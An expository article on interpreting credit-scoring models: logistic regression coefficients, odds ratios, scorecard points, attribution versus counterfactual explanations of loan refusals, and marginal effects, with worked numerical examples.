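# Explaining machine-learned credit decisions: coefficients, marginal effects and reasons for refusal

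## How credit scores are built and what people ask of them

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate, from a person's financial record, how likely they are to fail to repay a loan. Lenders use the estimate to approve or refuse applications, and often to set interest rates and credit limits. The practice dates to at least 1941, when David Durand applied a statistical classification method to instalment lending. By the 1990s the industry had settled on logistic regression, a formula that gives each input one fixed weight. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, trace this history and find that no other method has displaced logistic regression in regulated retail lending. A large part of the reason is that a regulator can read the weights off a table and check them one by one.

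Newer models are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simpler models, usually hundreds of decision trees. Ensembles often predict default better, but they have no table of weights, so explaining why an applicant scored badly requires other tools. People use those tools to answer several different questions, and easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

### From credit record to decision

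In 2007 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, described the usual way to build a credit score in *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its examiners' manual on credit cards. The lender starts with old accounts whose outcome it knows and sorts them into good and bad. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" usually covers debts at least 90 days overdue and debts the lender has written off. A sample normally holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, whose behaviour the lender has to guess because it never lent to them. Analysts may start with hundreds of facts about each borrower, and they keep a small group that predicts the outcome, such as payment history, current debt and length of time using credit. They assign points to each possible value of these facts, and a new applicant's score is the sum of their points.

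*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete example, a scorecard with 16 inputs built from 10,459 records of US customers who had asked for a credit line secured on their home. Everyone starts from 385 points, and each input adds or subtracts some. One input is utilisation, the share of a borrower's revolving credit limit (mostly credit cards) that is in use. Borrowers lose 13 points if they use more than about 59% of the limit and gain 8 if they use less than about 26%. At a score of 500, 50 borrowers are expected to repay for each one who defaults, and every additional 20 points doubles that ratio. The starting score of 385 therefore corresponds to a default probability of about 52%, which is also the default rate in that unusually risky sample.

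Most scores only rank people until the lender assigns a probability to each score. The lender uses an odds chart, which lists the share of past borrowers at each score who went bad, and has to keep checking the chart against its own customers. The FDIC gives the example of a chart that predicts one bad account in 20 at some score when the bank is seeing five in 20. The ranking may still be fine, but the probabilities are wrong, and the bank needs to recalibrate.

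The lender's last step is to set a cutoff, the level of risk at which it stops approving applications. A looser cutoff brings in more customers and more losses, and management picks the balance. Some lenders have a person review applications that score near the cutoff. Staff can also override the result, though the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff.

A hypothetical applicant asks to borrow 20,000 dollars. She has missed one payment in the past two years and uses 85% of her card limit. The lender's model estimates her default probability at 0.20, meaning that about one in five such borrowers will fail to repay within the set period. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 0.15, so it turns her down.

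Her default probability of 0.20 can also be written as odds or log odds. Odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so hers are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one default for every four repayments. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. The cutoff of 0.15 corresponds to odds of 0.176 and log odds of −1.73, so she is 0.35 above the cutoff in log odds.

Modellers put up with log odds because the contributions of different factors add up on that scale but not on the probability scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of default rises from 10% to 20% once an analyst learns about the applicant's revolving credit. This multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log odds. The same increase in log odds would raise a 1% risk to about 2.2% and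 a 50% risk to 69%.

### The models in outline

Logistic regression multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and treats the total as the log odds of default. If the total is z, the default probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each weight gives a fixed odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that input rises by a stated amount.

**A decision tree** sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no tests. It might first test whether utilisation is above 60% and, if so, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Each path ends in a group of past borrowers, and the prediction is the share of that group who defaulted.

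**A random forest** averages the predictions of several hundred such trees. Each tree is grown on a different random sample of the records, with a random subset of the inputs available at each test, so the trees make different mistakes.

**Gradient boosting** adds small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones and scaling down its contribution so that no single tree dominates.

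Lenders commonly judge all of these with two measures. One is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It equals the area under a curve that plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that Kanziga and colleagues tested on a standard set of Taiwanese credit card data reached 0.776.

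KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the widest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters that fall below the same score. In an example from 2006 workshop slides by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, 56.8% of defaulters and 30.4% of non-defaulters fell below a score of 40. This was the widest gap, so the KS was 26.5. KS depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. Halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, so lenders have to check calibration separately.

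### Three questions about one refusal

The lender's model for the refused applicant is a small logistic regression:

log odds = −4.36 + 0.50 × (missed payments) + 0.15 × (utilisation, in tens of percentage points) + 0.06 × (loan amount, in thousands of dollars)

*Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when one input changes and the others are held fixed. *Attribution* divides the gap between her score and a comparison score among the inputs. Here the comparison is an approved applicant with a default probability of 10%, so the gap is 0.81 in log odds. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

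| Input | Her value | Approved applicant | Default probability after a step up | Part of the 0.81 gap | Value that wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 29.2% (one more) | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 85% | 45% | 22.5% (ten points more) | 0.60 | 61% |
| Loan amount (dollars) | 20,000 | 16,500 | 21.0% (1,000 more) | 0.21 | 14,000 |

Missed payments rank first on sensitivity by a wide margin, although the ranking depends on the step size chosen for each input. They contribute nothing to the attribution, because the approved applicant missed one too, and utilisation accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Every row of the counterfactual column has a solution, but the solutions are not equally useful to the refused applicant. She cannot undo a missed payment, and cutting utilisation to 61% on a card limit of 30,000 dollars would mean paying off 7,200 dollars.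 Asking for 14,000 dollars instead of 20,000 requires no money up front, so she would probably want to hear about the loan amount.

The disagreement arises because the three questions are different, not because the model is opaque, since this model is about as transparent as a model can be.

Real loan data give the same result. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a logistic regression on 70% of a set of 71,938 three-year loans from the peer lending platform Lending Club, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone above a 23% default risk. They explained refusals with SHAP, an attribution method that averages a factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. They then searched for counterfactuals, the smallest sets of inputs that would reverse the refusal if set to the average borrower's values.

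SHAP ranked loan amount first for all four refused loans examined. The counterfactuals, or changes that would have led to approval, differed between applicants. For one applicant, reducing the loan amount alone was enough, and every other route required a higher income plus something else, such as a longer credit history. Another applicant had fifteen routes to approval, and the two applicants' lists had only the loan amount in common.

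They also tightened the cutoff for that second applicant by 2.5 percentage points, treating loan amount and income as the only things the applicant could change. Changing either one had been enough for approval, but now the applicant had to change both. SHAP gave each factor a weight of 0.5 in both cases, so an applicant reading the weights could not have told that approval had become harder.

The answers can differ even more when a model's inputs interact. In a constructed example from the same paper, three yes-or-no inputs produce a score of 22, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. The third input gets the largest attribution, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others, but switching it off lowers the score only to 2, so the decision doesn't change.

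Attributions can also mislead about how a score would respond to a change in an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP, whose attributions sum to the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, and which treat inputs separately when the model does. For moderately flexible models, including ordinary neural networks but not linear models, it proves that no user can rely on such attributions to do better than random guessing at whether raising an input will raise or lower the output. A positive attribution for income, for example, need not mean that more income would raise the score. The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions may still often point the right way in practice, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard data sets. It recommends changing the input and running the model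 again to see the effect, which takes little compute.

### Who asks which question

Sensitivity mainly concerns model validators, who check a model independently of the people who built it. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of guidance that US regulators first issued in 2011, recommended testing how small changes in inputs affect outputs, because an unexpectedly large response can indicate an unstable model. Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is more general and lists interpretability measures as one option for assessing a model's design.

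When a bank declines someone on a score, Sudjianto and Burakov write, the analyst needs to trace the poor score to particular things in the applicant's file, such as recent late payments or cards close to their limit. US law similarly requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The factors identified depend heavily on whom the applicant is compared with. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant's leading factor switched from delinquency to revolving credit when they compared the applicant with approved people whose payment histories were more alike.

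Refused applicants mostly want to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have changed the decision, and in particular a change they can make, which researchers call recourse. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness* (2026) treats recourse as a requirement for people denied credit. Attribution charts do not provide it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational guide to explanations of a credit model, says that its "what affected your score" chart explains the current score and does not predict what happens if the applicant changes something. It provides a separate what-if plot for that.

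People can read too much into even a correct counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes from a bank's suggested changes that still more income would also be fine, and that the offer will hold when she is two years older. Either assumption can be wrong if the model is complex. The invented applicant above can safely assume that borrowing even less would not hurt her, because less borrowing always lowers the risk score in her lender's formula.

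### What the model does and what the world does

All three questions are about the model. Whether changing an input would change the borrower's real chance of defaulting is a causal question, and the model's output cannot answer it. For example, if the applicant's brother lends her 7,200 dollars to pay down her card, her utilisation falls and the lender approves her, but she still owes the same total.

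Bücker and colleagues give a realistic case in which an input records whether one person or several are liable for a loan. In the past, lenders often added a second debtor when the first looked too weak alone, so loans with two debtors defaulted more. A model fitted to those records will improve an application's score when the second debtor is removed, even though the bank then has one fewer person to collect from. The model really is sensitive to that input, but acting on that sensitivity would be a mistake.

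Recourse also raises the causal question, because changing one part of an applicant's finances usually changes others. An applicant who closes a card to tidy up her record also lowers her total limit, which raises her utilisation. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) therefore separates counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change in inputs that flips a prediction, from recourse, and cites work on recommending actions when the causal links are only partly known. Knowledge of those links has to come from outside the model, for instance from an experiment or from assumptions that someone is willing to defend.

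## What a coefficient says in a logistic regression

A coefficient in a logistic regression is the weight on one input. It is the change in the log odds of default when that input rises by one unit. Few people think in log odds, so analysts usually convert coefficients into odds ratios, and lenders convert them into scorecard points. Both conversions are simple arithmetic, but the results are easy to misread. An odds ratio also depends on which other inputs the model contains.

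### The odds ratio

Write the model's log odds of default as

z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where a is a constant, each x is an input and each b is its coefficient. The default probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the repayment probability is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), so the odds of default are

p/(1 − p) = e^z

If x₁ rises by one unit, z rises by b₁ and the odds become e^(z + b₁), which equals e^z × e^(b₁). The odds are therefore multiplied by e^(b₁), which is called the odds ratio. The constant and the other inputs appear only in e^z, which cancels when the new odds are divided by the old, so the odds ratio is the same for every applicant.

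Suppose a model has a coefficient of 0.4 for every ten points of utilisation. The odds ratio is e^0.4 = 1.49, so ten more points of utilisation raise any borrower's odds of default by 49%. The effect on the probability of default depends on the borrower's starting probability.

| Default probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Default probability after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
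| 1% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.079 | 7.3% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.373 | 27.2% | 7.2 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 0.995 | 49.9% | 9.9 |
| 80% | 4.000 | 5.967 | 85.6% | 5.6 |

The same coefficient adds more than four times as many percentage points of risk for a borrower who starts at 40% as for one who starts at 5%.

People often take an odds ratio of 1.49 to mean "49% more likely to default". That is nearly right for the borrower at 5%, who becomes 46% more likely to default, but the borrower at 40% becomes only 25% more likely. According to *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (Norton and Dowd, 2018), this reading becomes inaccurate above a starting risk of about 10%. The refused applicant's starting risk is well above that, at 20%.

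The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit of its input. If the lender measured utilisation in single percentage points, the coefficient would be 0.04 and the odds ratio 1.04, which looks negligible, but the model would be the same. For the same reason, comparing a coefficient per missed payment with one per thousand dollars borrowed does not show which input matters more.

Odds ratios suit lenders because they stay the same when defaulters are oversampled. Defaults are rare, so lenders usually train their models on samples with a much higher share of defaulters than they have among their customers. The FDIC's typical sample has as many bad accounts as good ones. Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers default, and it keeps all of them for the sample but only one in 19 of the others. The odds of default in the sample are then 19 times too high for every kind of borrower. When an analyst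 divides one borrower's odds by another's, the 19s cancel, so the coefficients are unaffected. Only the constant needs correcting, by subtracting ln 19 = 2.94. Norton and Dowd advise against odds ratios for most purposes but accept them for similar samples in medicine, where researchers compare patients with a group of healthy people.

### From coefficients to points

Lenders usually divide each input, such as income or utilisation, into ranges, or bins, and replace the raw value with the bin's weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of all defaulters who fall in the bin to the share of all non-defaulters who do.

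Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two example scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. In the 105,000 training records, 17.6% of defaulters and 13.1% of non-defaulters had a monthly income of 2,692 or less. The weight of evidence for that income bin is ln(17.6/13.1) = 0.30. Some authors, including these two, divide the other way round, which only reverses the signs.

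The odds of default within a bin equal the overall odds multiplied by e raised to the bin's weight of evidence. Szepannek (2020) points out in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* that the log odds therefore rise linearly with weight of evidence. Logistic regression needs this linear relationship, which raw inputs often lack. For example, risk may rise steeply over one range of incomes and barely change over another.

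One of the two scorecards includes late payments of 30 to 59 days. The overall default rate in the training records was 6.7%.

| Late payments in the past two years | Weight of evidence | Default rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.532 | 4% | +8 |
| One | 0.882 | 15% | −13 |
| Two or more | 1.895 | 32% | −28 |

If late payments of this kind were the model's only input, the coefficient on their weight of evidence would be exactly 1, and the model would reproduce the default rates in the table. On the scorecard the coefficient is about 0.5, because the card also counts payments that were 60 or 90 days late, and many of the same people have those. In the raw records, the odds of default are 4.1 times as high for borrowers with one late payment as for borrowers with none. On the scorecard the ratio is 2.1, because the other inputs account for part of the difference.

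The last step is the scaling. Lenders want high scores to mean low risk, so they work with the odds of repayment, which are the odds of default turned upside down:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

The lender chooses how many points should double the odds of repayment, commonly 20. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so the factor must be 20/ln 2 = 28.85. The offset determines which score corresponds to given odds. An example in the documentation for toad, a software package for building scorecards, sets 600 points at 50 repayments per default, which requires an offset of 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1. *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, a tutorial from the software company SAS, sets 600 points at 30 repayments per default. Although 20 points double the odds on both scales, a score of 600 means a default probability of about 2% on the first and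 3.2% on the second.

Multiplying a coefficient by 28.85 converts it to score points. With a coefficient of 0.4, ten more percentage points of utilisation lower a borrower's score by 11.5 points. For a binned input, the analyst also multiplies by the weight of evidence, so one late payment lowers the score by 28.85 × 0.51 × 0.882, or 13 points.

Once utilisation is binned, a single odds ratio per ten percentage points no longer describes its effect, and the reader needs the table of points instead. On the scorecard that Bücker and colleagues built from home equity applications, an applicant loses 10 score points when utilisation rises from 59% to 60%, and no more when it rises from there to 95%.

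A lot therefore depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Poretschkin and Naeven describe two common rules: each bin should hold at least 5% of the records, and the weight of evidence should move in one direction as the input rises. The home equity scorecard breaks both rules in one place. Applicants with 12 or 13 revolving accounts that carry a balance lose 25 points, while those with 14 or more lose only 9. Each group is about 1% of the sample, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But an applicant with 13 such accounts could gain 16 points by running up a balance on one more account.

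Missing values cause a similar problem. Szepannek notes that regulators may require that withholding information never improve a score. On the scorecard with the late payments above, an applicant who leaves the income field blank gains 3 points and one who reports an income below 3,332 loses 5, so someone on a low income would score higher by leaving the field blank.

### Why reasons are easy to list

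A score is a sum of points, and the points for each input depend only on that input. On the scale with an offset of 487, the refused applicant scores 527 against a cutoff of 537. Her missed payment, which has a coefficient of 0.50, lowers her score by 14.4 points, and would lower it by the same amount if she were borrowing half as much or had no card debt.

Bücker and colleagues explain a low score by subtracting the average applicant's points on each input from the applicant's own points, and giving the inputs with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. On their scorecard, an applicant who uses 70% of her credit limit, whose accounts are 50 months old on average, and who was last late a year ago gets −13, −13 and −8 points for these. The average applicant gets roughly zero on all three, so these inputs put her about 34 points below average, and the lender can name high utilisation and young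 accounts ahead of the late payment. The order of the subtractions doesn't affect the result.

Some lenders spread the starting points evenly over the inputs so that every entry on the card is positive. This adds the same constant to every category of an input, so the differences between its categories don't change.

### Correlated inputs and reversed signs

When the ratio has defaulters in the numerator, a positive weight of evidence means that a bin has more defaults than average, so the coefficient on the weight of evidence should be zero or positive. Zheng, Erihe and colleagues (2020), in *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard*, point out that a negative coefficient would lower the estimated odds of default for the categories in which more people default. Negative coefficients do occur, usually because two inputs carry nearly the same information.

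Suppose a lender records both total utilisation and average utilisation per card, which are almost equal for most people. If the log odds of default rise by 0.4 for every ten-point increase in utilisation, coefficients of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.7 and −0.3 all give nearly the same prediction for nearly everyone, because each pair adds up to 0.4. Which pair the fitting produces depends on the few borrowers for whom the two measures differ. A model with the third pair may rank borrowers well, but a list of reasons taken from it would count higher average utilisation per card in an applicant's favour.

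A negative sign isn't always a mistake. A coefficient compares borrowers who are alike on every other input, and among them a factor that looks bad on its own may be harmless. Lenders still have to explain the sign, so most remove the factor.

Analysts usually deal with correlated inputs by dropping some of them. Poretschkin and Naeven remove any input with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning that the other inputs together account for more than 90% of its variation. Szepannek prefers to look at the correlations before fitting a model, because an expert can then choose which of several similar inputs to keep.

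Zheng and colleagues instead prevent negative coefficients during the fitting by resetting any that fall below zero to zero after each step. They tried this on four million records held jointly by a Chinese bank and a payment company, where encryption made repeated refitting very slow. Nine of the 14 candidate inputs received positive coefficients. The other five dropped out, including the one that ranked third when each input was judged alone. An input with a coefficient of zero can never appear among the reasons for a refusal, so an applicant might wrongly conclude that the lender considers it irrelevant.

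### Interaction terms

An input has a single odds ratio only if the model has no interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on the value of another. Suppose the lender adds the product of utilisation and missed payments to the formula, with a coefficient of 0.2, and keeps the coefficient of 0.4 on utilisation. Ten more points of utilisation now multiply the odds by e^0.4 = 1.49 for someone with no missed payments, by e^0.6 = 1.82 for someone with one, and by e^0.8 = 2.23 for someone with two. The coefficient of 0.4 gives the full effect of utilisation only for people with no missed payments. Each missed payment multiplies the odds ratio for utilisation by e^0.2 = 1.22.

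*Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a systematic review of clinical trials in leading medical journals, found that researchers in more than 80% of the trials misread interaction coefficients as direct measures of how a treatment's effect differed between patients. A treatment can change the probability of an outcome by different amounts in different groups even when the interaction coefficient is zero.

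Ordinary scorecards mostly avoid the difficulty by leaving interactions out, since analysts bin one input at a time. If high utilisation raises risk more for people who have missed payments, such a scorecard will understate their risk and overstate other people's. An analyst can add a combined input, such as high utilisation together with a recent missed payment. Szepannek writes that finding the relevant combinations takes a lot of business experience, and passes on a suggestion to use random forests to look for candidates.

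### Comparing odds ratios across models

Adding an input to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when the new input is unrelated to the old ones, which doesn't happen in ordinary linear regression. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, shows this with artificial data on university entry, in which IQ and sex both affect entry but are unrelated to each other. The odds ratio for IQ is 2.24 when IQ is the only input and 2.69 once the model includes sex.

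The same thing happens with the borrowers in the first table. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have steady work and a 5% default probability, and the other half have irregular work and a 40% default probability. Utilisation is unrelated to work. Ten more points of utilisation multiply everyone's odds by 1.49, which raises the two groups' default probabilities to 7.3% and 49.9%. A lender that doesn't know who has steady work sees only the average probability rise from 22.5% to 28.6%, which is a rise in odds from 0.290 to 0.400, a ratio of 1.38. The lender would estimate a coefficient of 0.32 instead of 0.4 and deduct 9.2 points instead of 11.5, although each borrower's odds ratio is 1.49.

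Norton and Dowd explain why coefficients change when an input is added. They suppose that a borrower defaults when a hidden quantity, something like financial strain, passes a threshold. The inputs explain only part of the strain. Because strain is never observed, it has no natural unit, and logistic regression sets one by fixing the spread of the unexplained part. Adding an input that predicts default shrinks the unexplained part, and the unit with it, so every coefficient becomes larger. Each coefficient therefore estimates the effect of an input on strain divided by the spread of the unexplained part.

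Mood measured the distortion by running 1,000 simulations in which the true coefficient was 1 and the omitted input was unrelated to the one of interest. The estimate averaged 0.95 when the omitted input had a coefficient of 0.5, 0.84 when it had a coefficient of 1, and 0.61 when it had a coefficient of 2. In Norton and Dowd's example, adding two unrelated inputs raised one odds ratio from 1.73 to 6.31 and another from 2.72 to 38.66. But those two inputs largely determined the outcome, and credit files rarely contain anything that informative, so changes between real scorecards are probably closer in size to Mood's.

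This matters most to model validators. If a lender adds bank transaction data and the coefficient on utilisation rises from 0.32 to 0.40, the rise does not necessarily mean that utilisation has become more important or that the old model was wrong. Coefficients may also differ between scorecards for new and existing customers because one group's defaults are harder to predict, even if both scorecards use identical inputs. According to a rough check that Mood relays, a difference in unexplained variation is the likely cause if nearly all the coefficients are larger in one group.

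Omitting an input that is unrelated to the others shrinks all the coefficients by about the same proportion and does not change their signs, so the order of the reasons for a refusal stays nearly the same.

Buis (2015) answered Mood in a talk, *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*, and the defence has some merit. An odds ratio of 1.38 is correct for a lender that knows nothing about its borrowers' work. Mood accepts that neither figure is inherently wrong, since one describes the whole population and the other describes people whose job situation is known. The problem arises when someone quotes an odds ratio without naming the other variables in the model.

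The average change in probability is much steadier than the odds ratio. In the example with steady and irregular work, ten more points of utilisation raise the average default probability by 6.1 percentage points whether or not the lender knows which kind of work a borrower has. In Norton and Dowd's simulation, the input's odds ratio rose from 2.72 to 38.66, while its average effect on the probability rose only from 19.7 to 20.3 percentage points per unit. In a follow-up article, Mood (2017) described a widespread change in how researchers report logistic regressions, and many now give the average change in probability instead of the odds ratio.

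## Marginal effects: how much the probability moves when an input changes

A marginal effect is how much a borrower's predicted default probability changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Lenders forecast losses in probabilities, so a marginal effect is often closer to what they want to know than an odds ratio is. It is also easier to explain. Agresti, Tarantola and Varriale report in *Simple Ways to Interpret Effects in Modeling Binary Data* that colleagues in government and industry can find odds ratios hard to interpret. Unlike an odds ratio, a marginal effect differs from one borrower to the next, so anyone who quotes one has to say which borrower it applies to.

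### Slopes and steps

Analysts use two definitions. The derivative is the slope of the probability curve at the borrower's current position. In a logistic regression, the slope of the default probability p with respect to the log odds z is p(1 − p). An input with coefficient b moves z by b per unit, so

derivative = b·p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a default probability of 50%, where it equals 0.25, so the derivative never exceeds a quarter of the coefficient.

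The forward difference is the prediction after a stated step h minus the prediction before it:

forward difference = f(x + h) − f(x)

Here f is the model's predicted probability, and all inputs except x keep their values. The table applies both definitions to three applicants, using the coefficient of 0.4 per ten points of utilisation. All figures are in percentage points.

| Default probability now | Derivative, per ten points | Forward difference, ten points more | Five times the derivative | Forward difference, fifty points more |
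|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 32.0 | 44.9 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 9.1 | 48.0 | 31.7 |

When credit use changes by ten percentage points, the derivative and the exact change in probability differ by less than one percentage point. For a fifty-point increase, such as from 30% to 80% of the limit, the derivative is badly wrong. Using it, we would predict that the applicant's default probability rises from 60% to 108%.

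The error arises because people read the derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, which assumes that the curve continues in a straight line. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the error is almost as large as the true change. The paper recommends forward differences, which give the exact change in the prediction for any model and any step size. It adds that derivatives are nearly useless for tree ensembles, whose predictions move in jumps.

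A scorecard with binned inputs also moves in jumps. On the home equity scorecard described earlier, the slope for utilisation is zero at both 55% and 65%, because the whole 10-point loss happens at about 59%. A forward difference from 55% to 65% picks up the loss. So does one from 55% to 95%, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the score falls by a quarter of a point for each extra percentage point of utilisation. To guard against this, Scholbeck and colleagues add a second number that measures how closely the prediction follows a straight line over the step.

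The analyst also has to choose the size and direction of the step. One more missed payment would raise the refused applicant's default probability by 9.2 points, and one fewer would lower it by 6.8. The derivative is 8.0, which matches neither change, and missed payments come only in whole numbers. The step also has to end within the range covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on inputs between −5 and 5 and found that the effects of a one-unit step became erratic for inputs above 4. A lender would have the same problem if it added ten points of utilisation to borrowers who already use 95% of their limits.

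A forward difference can measure the effect of changing several inputs at once, which is useful when an applicant is willing to make more than one change. The refused applicant would lower her probability by 2.3 points if she used ten points less of her credit limit, and by 2.7 points if she borrowed 3,000 dollars less. Doing both would lower it by 4.8 points, slightly less than the sum of the two.

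### Switching between categories

Categorical inputs such as housing status have no slope, so the usual method is to choose a base category and measure how the applicant's predicted probability changes when it is replaced with each of the others. Suppose a lender's coefficients are 0 for outright owners, 0.2 for owners with a mortgage and 0.6 for renters. A renter with a 20% probability of default would have a 12.1% probability as an outright owner and 14.4% as an owner with a mortgage. With outright ownership as the base, the effect of having a mortgage is 2.3 percentage points and the effect of renting is 7.9.

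The figure for a mortgage compares two hypothetical versions of this applicant, one with a mortgage and one who owns outright, but she is in neither category. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer to start from the person's actual category. For her, owning outright would then lower the predicted probability by 7.9 points, and having a mortgage would lower it by 5.6 points. The predictions are the same either way, but only these two figures describe changes to her own situation.

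### One number for many applicants

Reports usually need a single figure for each input, and there are three common ways to get one.

The *average marginal effect* is the mean of the individual effects. For the three applicants above, the derivatives average (1.9 + 6.4 + 9.6)/3 = 6.0 points.

The *marginal effect at the mean* sets every input to its average and then calculates one effect. In a logistic regression without interactions, average inputs give the average log odds, which is −1.31 for these three applicants. This corresponds to a default probability of 21.3%, so the effect is 0.4 × 0.213 × 0.787, or 6.7 percentage points.

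The *marginal effect at representative values* uses inputs the analyst chooses. For someone exactly at a 15% cutoff, the effect is 5.1 points.

The average effect suits questions about a whole portfolio. If every applicant used ten more percentage points of their limit, the model would predict 6.2 more defaults per hundred applicants, the average of the forward differences. The effect at chosen values suits questions about a particular person or people near the cutoff. The effect at the mean describes a typical applicant, who may not exist.

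Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, uses a health survey of 10,335 people in which the average person is 0.525 female and 0.105 black. Credit data contain similar averages. The lender in the last section has half its borrowers in steady work (5% default probability) and half in irregular work (40%), so its average borrower is half in steady work, with a default probability of 15.8%. The marginal effect of ten points of utilisation is 5.3 points for this average borrower, but 1.9 for a real borrower in steady work and 9.6 for one in irregular work. The average marginal effect, 5.8 points, doesn't describe any borrower either, but it gives roughly the right total for the portfolio.

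Holding inputs at their means can also produce impossible combinations. Williams fitted a diabetes model that included both age and age squared, and used an older command in the statistics program Stata to predict the risk at age 70. The command set age to 70 but left age squared at its sample mean of 2,559 instead of 4,900, so it predicted a risk of 37.3% rather than 10.3%. A lender whose model contains the product of utilisation and missed payments could make the same mistake by changing utilisation without updating the product.

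The effect at the mean becomes less reliable as models become more flexible. In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth (2025) built a neural network whose coefficients equal the marginal effects at the mean. The network adjusts each coefficient according to the person's other inputs, and the adjustment is zero when those inputs are at their averages. In their test formula, the first input has an effect of 3 at the mean, but differentiating the formula gives an effect of about 9 when the second input is half a unit above its mean and about −3 when it is half a unit below. They acknowledge that the effect at the mean can misrepresent an input's relevance in highly nonlinear models. They argue that their design avoids this by keeping the linear part separate, but the coefficient is still a poor guide to the input's effect for any one person.

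Averages can also make an important input look irrelevant, because effects of opposite sign cancel. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest splitting people into groups with similar effects and reporting an average for each. In a logistic regression without interactions or squared terms, effects can't cancel, because p(1 − p) is always positive, so every borrower's effect has the same sign as the coefficient.

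### Interactions on the probability scale

In every logistic regression, the effect of one input on the probability depends on the values of the other inputs, even without an interaction term. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction coefficient can therefore be a poor measure of the size of the interaction on the probability scale, and may even have the opposite sign.

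Let b₁ and b₂ be the coefficients of two inputs and c the coefficient of their product. The effect of x₁ is its derivative, and the interaction is the rate at which that derivative changes as x₂ rises, which mathematicians call a cross-derivative:

c·p(1 − p) + (b₁ + c·x₂)(b₂ + c·x₁)·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

Researchers usually looked only at c. If c is zero, the first part disappears but the second becomes b₁b₂·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero only if the default probability is 50% or one of the inputs has no effect. With coefficients of 0.4 for utilisation and 0.5 for each missed payment, a missed payment increases the effect of utilisation by about 1.9 points for the applicant at 20% and 0.9 points for the applicant at 5%, and reduces it by 1.0 point for the applicant at 60%.

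For two yes-or-no inputs, the interaction is a difference between two differences. Suppose the coefficients are 1.0 for high utilisation, 1.5 for a recent missed payment and 0.2 for their product. The table gives the default probabilities for two applicants who differ in their other inputs.

| High utilisation | Missed payment | Safer applicant | Riskier applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0% | 40.0% |
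| Yes | No | 5.3% | 64.4% |
| No | Yes | 8.4% | 74.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 23.3% | 90.8% |

High utilisation adds 3.3 percentage points to the safer applicant's risk of default without a missed payment and 14.9 with one, so the interaction is 11.7 points. For the riskier applicant it adds 24.4 points without a missed payment and 15.9 with one, so the interaction is −8.5 points, even though the interaction coefficient is 0.2 for both. The riskier applicant is already close to certain default, so the probability has little room to rise.

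Most lenders have few applicants that risky, so they are more likely to make the opposite mistake. If the product term had a coefficient of −0.2, high utilisation would multiply the odds by less for people who had missed a payment than for those who hadn't. But it would add more to the safer applicant's risk, 8.5 percentage points with a missed payment and 3.3 without one.

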